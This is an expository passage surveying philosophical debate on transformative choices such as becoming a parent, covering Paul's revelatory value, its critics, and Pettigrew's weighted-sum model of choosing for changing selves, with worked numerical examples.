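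The method is ingenious because it requires knowing only whether the unknown value is positive or negative. But few people have made enough transformative choices to reveal a reliable pattern, and how well moving abroad went may be poor evidence of how parenthood would go. The last condition is also demanding, since the new life has to match everything good about the old one before the experience of living it counts. The method has little to offer someone who doesn't yet know whether she wants a child, the person Paul is most concerned about.

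### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's solution is to choose by revelatory value, the value of finding out what the new life is like. Bykvist agrees that curiosity is a good reason to try durian if the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake, but he and others doubt that the same reasoning can support a decision to have a child.

Bykvist asks how a prospective parent could know the value of discovering what parenthood is like. If the value lies in how the discovery feels, she seems to face her original problem again, since she has never felt it. Paul might say that all discoveries feel much the same, but Bykvist reports from experience that learning what Vegemite tastes like was quite different from learning what it is like to be a parent. Paul might instead say that discoveries have enough in common for us to estimate the value of a new one from earlier ones. But then a prospective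 parent could estimate the value of parenthood in the same way, from her experience of love, devotion and lack of sleep, and she would not need to appeal to discovery.

He suggests a simpler account, in which discovering what something is like has value if a person wants to know. She may want to know for its own sake, because she hopes to enjoy the experience, or because she wants people to think her daring. She can easily know that she has this desire, so the account solves the first problem. But it also makes discovery an ordinary value, which she can weigh against morality and her own welfare without reframing the decision.

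Once discovery is weighed like any other value, it will often count for little. Kauppinen gives 10 points to finding out what it is like to be a parent and 5 to finding out what it is like to remain childless. Whichever option a person chooses, she gains one discovery and misses the other, so having a child scores 10 − 5 = 5 and remaining childless scores 5 − 10 = −5. That difference of 10 is small beside an experience that might be worth anything from −100 to 100. If unknown subjective value can outweigh everything else, it can also outweigh the value of discovery.

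Paul proposes judging the options by discovery alone, so she might reject the comparison. Kauppinen answers that you can't make a choice rational by ignoring the most important values, any more than you can rationally choose a restaurant by its food alone when you also care about the price. Another difficulty, which his figures illustrate, is that a childless person will discover what it is like to grow old without children, so Paul can't describe remaining childless simply as refusing discovery. Kauppinen notes that Paul told him in correspondence that she did not fully endorse the claim that revelatory value is enough to justify major life decisions.

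The proposal also gives no guidance to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and joining a religious order. Both would teach her something she can't learn any other way. In 2019 Paul answered that such a person chooses "to discover one kind of life over another", and that the question is which future self she wants to discover. This gives her two things to compare, but she still needs some reason to prefer one unknown self to the other. If she relies on what she has heard about parents and nuns, she is using the kind of outside information that Paul originally thought insufficient. Without such information, it is hard to see what she could base her preference on.

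Bykvist also objects that wanting to know what parenthood or war feels like is usually a frivolous reason to become a parent or go to war. Having a child creates a person with interests of her own, who may one day have children herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that Paul could treat this as a moral objection, which would apply equally to people who have children for their own happiness. *Choosing to be changed* makes the related objection that a choice based only on revelation leaves out moral reasons and the role a person's practical identity should play in a major decision.

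Paul's 2019 reply does more to meet this objection than the others. She describes choosing parenthood as choosing to rebuild yourself and your life around your child, which is much more than idle curiosity. But this describes the choice from the parent's side, and a good parent should also ask what kind of life the child would have. Paul can include that question because she accepts that moral values matter, but discovery is then only part of the decision and can't settle it alone.

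Paul replies that Bykvist goes wrong by discussing the unknown experience separately from the change in the person. She doesn't explain in her reply how anyone can know the value of a discovery or why other values could not swamp it. Bykvist had compared her cases to decisions in which people know that they can't yet grasp some of the possible outcomes, such as future scientific discoveries. Paul accepts the comparison and adds another example, the decision whether to create an AI that could surpass humans at everything. But she thinks that in life-defining choices the new experience matters so much because it also changes who you are.

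This emphasis on the self works well for people who do not want children. Others often tell them that they would be happier as parents and don't know what is good for them. Paul replies that a person may accept the prediction and still refuse, without being confused or stubborn, because she prefers to remain who she is. This seems right, but the explanation doesn't rely on the value of discovery. It relies on what the person cares about now, and Paul would have to say why those concerns may decide the matter when she would have different ones as a parent.

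### Aspiration and commitment

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard objects that Paul cannot explain why one discovery should matter more to us than another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes her view, people often act for the sake of something whose value they only partly grasp. An aspiring wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but she has some idea that there is something worth learning to appreciate. Callard calls the student's reasons for taking a course or trying difficult wines *proleptic*. They are provisional, and as the student learns more, she understands better what she was aiming at.

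On this view, becoming a parent is less of a leap than it looks. Prospective parents often spend a long time thinking about the decision and learning about parenthood, and the moment they decide is part of that process. Callard can also explain how someone chooses between parenthood and a religious order, because the person may have a better sense of what is valuable in one of them. The account fits people who already feel drawn to a new life. It is less helpful to a woman who becomes pregnant unexpectedly and has a few weeks to decide, or to anyone who feels no pull in either direction.

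Chang thinks Paul should look for transformation in the choice itself rather than in what follows it. In an *event-based* transformation, as in Paul's examples, something that happens after your choice changes you. That event need not be an experience. Chang suggests that Steve Jobs was transformed more by the fact that Apple fired him than by how it felt. In a *choice-based* transformation, making the choice changes you. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. The decision may make her a different person before she treats any patients.

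Chang's explanation is that committing yourself to an option can create a new reason to choose it. Most theories of rational choice don't allow this, because it seems to let people justify anything. If choosing were enough to create a reason, a gangster could give himself a good reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang therefore limits the power to cases where a person's other reasons do not settle what she should do. Suppose the reasons for and against having a child leave a couple undecided. By committing themselves to being parents, they gain a further reason to have the child and make themselves people for whom that choice is rational.

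This suits Paul's hardest cases, where she says that objective values leave the matter open. It also gives the couple something to do besides wait for more information. But Chang's condition requires that their other reasons have actually run out, not just that the couple don't know what those reasons are. If parenthood would be terrible for them, they have a strong reason against it whether or not they know it. Chang can set this worry aside because she believes people can give most experiences at least a rough value in advance. Someone who agrees with Paul about our ignorance can't be sure when a commitment is appropriate.

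### Interfering with other people's choices

Farbod Akhlaghi uses the value of discovery to argue that we have a moral duty not to interfere with other people's "autonomous self-making". Interfering with someone's important personal decisions is generally wrong, and he thinks it is even harder to defend when she chooses a transformative experience to discover who she will become, because she is then making herself into someone through her own choice.

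This argument avoids some of the objections to Paul, because a friend may have good reason to respect someone's decision to have a child for the sake of discovery even if discovery is a poor basis for it. But the duty as Akhlaghi states it concerns people who choose in order to discover who they will become. Many parents have a child for other reasons, such as love for a partner, and their decisions seem to deserve just as much respect. This suggests that the argument depends mostly on autonomy. The duty also presumably has limits when a choice puts others at risk, such as the choice to fight in an unjust war to discover what it is like.

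Paul's proposal that people choose by whether they want to discover what a new experience is like gives no direct answer when one person has to choose for another. Surgeons usually fit cochlear implants before a deaf child is three, so the parents have to decide whether the child will grow up hearing. They can't leave the choice to the child, because by the time she is old enough to make it, the best age for the operation will have passed.

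## Choosing when the choice will change your values

Even if a person knew exactly how she would feel about a new life, she would still have to decide how much those later feelings should count now. In the dialogue *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses how far evidence from other people should guide her. If vampires love being vampires, for example, the evidence suggests that she should become one.

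Paul replies that such evidence deserves attention but doesn't settle the choice. If becoming a vampire is what makes you glad to be one, your gladness isn't an independent check on whether you chose well, because it may show only that the change worked. The same is true of people's contentment after a frontal lobotomy. Vampires can tell you about the person you would become, but Paul asks why you should care now what "some alien version of you" would enjoy.

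The lobotomy case shows that later contentment is not enough to justify a choice, but not that later approval counts for nothing. A lobotomy damages the patient's ability to judge his own life, which is a reason to distrust his contentment that doesn't apply to parents. Someone who learns to love opera also approves of the result because she has changed, and few people would dismiss her opinion for that reason. Her earlier tastes also came partly from the life she had led until then.

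Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but a nudge that changes her values may produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Pettigrew agrees that this is a problem and looks for a better test, based on his general account of choosing when your values will change.

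### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew developed that account in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew he would dislike having less time for his friends as a parent, but he had also watched friends come to value time with their children more.

Pettigrew first rejects some simpler answers. If you always use the values you will have when you live with the result, you should change your values whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy. If you always use your present values, you can never give them up unless doing so happens to serve them. Another answer is that some ways of life are objectively better than others, so your future opinion is evidence about which is best. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others, but he finds it implausible that there is a fact about whether a life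 among books is better than a life in nature, and by how much, as this answer requires.

His own proposal, the *aggregate utility solution*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In a plan for the book on the University of Bristol's website, he calls a person's values at a given time her *local* utility function. She makes decisions using her *global* utility function, a weighted average of the local ones.

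1. She lists the possible states of the world. Each state specifies what happens around her and what her utilities are at each relevant time.
2. For each act and state, she finds the utility that each of her selves in that state gives to the outcome.
3. She multiplies each of these utilities by a weight for that self and adds the results. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1.
4. She multiplies each total by her present credence in the state, given the act, and adds these up. She then chooses the act with the highest result.

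With selves 1 to n and weights α₁ to αₙ, the global utility of doing A in state s is U(A & s) = α₁u₁(A & s) + … + αₙuₙ(A & s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman now gives adopting a child a utility of 2 and not adopting 5. If she adopts, the parent she becomes will give adopting 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same, so not adopting scores 5 however she weights her present and later selves. If she weights them equally, adopting scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and she should adopt. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.7, adopting scores only 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1, and she should not. The two options tie when the weight on her present self is 4/7, or about 0.57.

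The parent's rating of the childless life isn't counted, because the woman never becomes that parent if she doesn't adopt. In the earlier example, a woman who loves her life without children rated parenthood at 3 and her present life at 8, but as a parent would rate them at 9 and 4. If her present and future ratings get equal weight, parenthood scores 6 and the childless life 8, assuming that her values stay the same if she remains childless. Parenthood would score higher only if she gave the parent's rating more than five-sixths of the weight.

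With the fine-graining response, the method can also handle uncertainty about what the parent will value. In the adoption example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the parent will assign adopting a utility of 9 and a 40% chance that she will assign it 1. With equal weights, adopting gets 5.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.9, which is less than 5.

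Pettigrew thinks an agent should combine her utilities from different times but use only her present credences. Her selves at those times all want accurate beliefs, so she serves them all by using the best evidence she has, including evidence about what she will later believe. They share no such aim in what they value, and Pettigrew thinks her other selves would have grounds for complaint if she used only her present utilities.

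### Why utilities and not preferences

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits a seemingly simpler approach, which is to ask which option each self prefers and combine the answers as in an election. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions that seem reasonable: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; no individual's ranking always decides the result; and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

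Pettigrew is willing to give up the last condition. His main objection to combining rankings is that they leave out how strongly each self cares. In one of his examples, three individuals give option A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. A second group gives A utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and B utilities of 4, 10 and 4. In both groups the first and third individuals prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method based on rankings must treat the groups alike. But A has the higher average utility in the first group (7 to 3), while B has the higher average in the second (6 to 4).

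Pettigrew also rejects averaging people's expected utilities, because people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rescuers can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Kai is certain the miners are in shaft A and Leo is certain they are in shaft B, so both think some shaft should be blocked. If their beliefs get equal weight, blocking either shaft saves an expected five miners and blocking neither saves nine. Pettigrew concludes that we should combine people's reasons before working out what the group should do.

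Matthias Hild identified a problem with this. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura assigns a utility of 3 to seeing the biopic and −5 to seeing the drama, and is 75% confident that the film is the biopic. Noni's utilities and credences are the other way round. Each gives going to the film an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. But their average utility is −1 for the biopic and −1 for the drama. So they should go if they describe the outcome as "seeing *Washington*", but stay at home if they also specify what kind of film it is.

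Pettigrew thinks his solution faces the same problem. He answers that a person should describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will care about, so that further detail would not change the utility any of them assigns. That standard gives a principled place to stop, but it is hard to meet before a transformative experience. A prospective parent, for example, may not know which features of a child's life she will come to care about.

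### Measuring two selves on one scale

Utilities have no natural unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Halving all the parent's numbers would represent her preferences equally well, but her 9 for adopting would become 4.5. With equal weights, adopting would then score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25, so the woman should no longer adopt, although nothing about her or the parent has changed. No choice of weights would favour adopting, since both selves give it less than 5. The weighted sum is therefore meaningful only if the two selves' utilities are on the same scale. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with raising this problem for different selves in 2015. Economists had long discussed it for different people.

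The zero point matters too. In an ordinary group, adding a constant to one member's utilities raises every option equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the parent exists only if the woman adopts, so subtracting 4 from all the parent's utilities lowers the value of adopting to 3.5 and leaves the value of not adopting at 5.

Pettigrew considers several ways to fix the scale. The economist John Harsanyi thought we could compare two people's utilities by imagining being each of them. Pettigrew doubts he could imagine being a parent well enough to do this, and notes that Paul's book denies it is possible. Another rule sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But under this rule, a man who imagines ever worse tortures raises the value of his lemon ice cream, because it is now further above his worst outcome.

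A third suggestion is to find things the person values equally before and after the change. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri may become a police officer, which would make her value conformity more. She might say chocolate ice cream matters to her as much as it ever did. But a complete outcome in which she eats it also includes her career, which she now values differently. If ice cream adds the same amount to her life as before, that would fix the unit of her scale but not its zero.

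He settles on *matching intervals*, in which a person compares how much her opinion of one outcome has changed with how far apart two outcomes were for her before the change. Suppose the woman now gives −5 to adopting and losing her job, and 2 to adopting and keeping it, a gap of 7. If she can later tell that her opinion of adopting and keeping her job has risen by that same amount, her utility for it as a parent is 2 + 7 = 9. A second match, for a different outcome, fixes the unit and the zero of her scale as a parent.

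This explains what it would mean for the parent's 9 to be on the same scale as the present self's 2. It helps less before the decision, because the self best placed to make the comparison doesn't exist yet. The woman could ask adoptive parents how much their values changed, but she would need to know how their scales compare with hers, which brings back the problem of comparing different people. But she may not need an exact answer. With equal weights, adopting is the better choice whenever the parent's utility for it is above 8, so rough evidence that the figure is well above or below 8 could be enough.

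Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, uses the earlier argument about risk to criticize how Pettigrew measures utilities. Suppose your best outcome has utility 10 and your worst 0. If you are indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, that third outcome has utility 7.5. To measure the value of climbing Everest this way, you have to imagine reaching the summit for certain. Randell thinks this changes what you are valuing, since the danger is part of what makes the climb worthwhile. She says the same of becoming a teacher. A teacher risks growing as jaded as some of her colleagues, and can be proud of having helped her students despite that risk.

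Pettigrew suggested to Randell that a person could assign utilities to acts and outcomes together, so that the utilities include the act's riskiness. Randell thinks a similar move, writing the risk into the description of the outcome, still treats the risk as something the climber is guaranteed to face or overcome. Her objection seems to work against the gambling test. But Pettigrew uses that test only as a fallible measure of how strongly someone desires an outcome, not as a definition of utility. A climber could instead judge directly whether they prefer a dangerous ascent to a safe one more strongly than they prefer the safe one to staying at home. The objection is also weaker for parenthood, since Randell accepts that dangers to a child only make the experience worse.

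### How much each self should count

The second half of Pettigrew's book is about the weights. He argues against the philosopher Richard Brandt's view that past values are irrelevant to what you should do now. A standard counterexample to that view is Bill, a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not call one, which suggests that his past values still count. Pettigrew's explanation is that Bill still holds his atheist values and fear is tempting him to act against them. If Bill had sincerely converted a week earlier, we would not object to his calling a priest.

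Pettigrew finds better support in a case about sacrifice. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and wanted her to go to university. Roshni may reasonably give that wish some weight after her grandmother's death. In the parallel case, Blandine spent years preparing for a music career, but lost interest and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without their work she would not have a university place. When friends invite her to join a band, she may give some weight to what those selves wanted.

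One difference is that the grandmother still had her wish when she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves still had its values when it ceased to exist, too. This reply will persuade only someone who already thinks of a person as a series of selves. Most people who give up an ambition think they have changed their minds, and don't feel they owe anything to the person they used to be.

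To weight future selves, Pettigrew draws on Derek Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, the overlap between two selves in memories, values and character. As Burri (2022) explains in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble your present one. Selves further in the future will then usually count for less, since people's values tend to drift over time. A transformative experience can have the same effect much sooner. The more parenthood would change the woman in the adoption example, the less weight her future self as a parent gets, and adopting becomes the worse choice once that self has less than 3/7 of the total weight.

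These are suggestions about what is reasonable. Burri points out that rationality requires only that the weights sum to 1, and argues that the theory therefore gives limited practical guidance. Her example is Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, partly because he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, though her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could let moral considerations affect the weights, but then the hard part of the decision is choosing the weights, and the formula doesn't help with that. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that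 any work in decision theory could do much better.

The lobotomy case raises the same difficulty. Suppose a drug makes people content with a dull, passive life. A woman now values taking it at 2 and her ordinary life at 5, but after taking it she would value having done so at 9. These are the numbers in the adoption example, so giving her present and future values equal weight favors taking the drug. Pettigrew can say that the drugged self is too unlike her to deserve equal weight, but becoming a parent might change her just as much. To separate the cases, he would have to consider how the new values arise or whether they are worth having. He discusses the idea that some values are formed in an impermissible way, such as through a drug or a blow to the head, but the weighted sum doesn't determine which ways are impermissible.

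### Is a future self like another person?

Paul's reply to Bloom suggests one reason to resist Pettigrew's method. In the post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. When you decide for a group of people, its members already exist and can object if you ignore them. But the parent in the adoption example will exist only if the woman adopts, so she wrongs nobody if she ignores the parent's values and remains childless.

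Pettigrew's framework partly allows for this, since the parent's utilities count only in the state where she exists. But those utilities can still make adopting the better option. Pettigrew could answer that if the woman adopts, someone will have to live with the result, and it would be strange to ignore how good that life will be for her. This is a good reason to give the parent some weight, but it doesn't show that the woman should treat the parent's values as a rival claim to be balanced against her own. She might care about her future happiness because it will be hers, and still refuse to become someone who wants different things.

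Randell notes that Isaacs sees no need for a compromise between selves, because a person's present utilities can already take her future ones into account. On this view, the woman's 2 for adopting may already reflect how happy she would be as a parent. If she then averages it with the 9 she would give as a parent, she counts that happiness twice. Pettigrew would have to ask her for a figure that leaves out her later satisfaction, but many people considering having a child could not say how much they value it apart from whether they would be glad they had done it.
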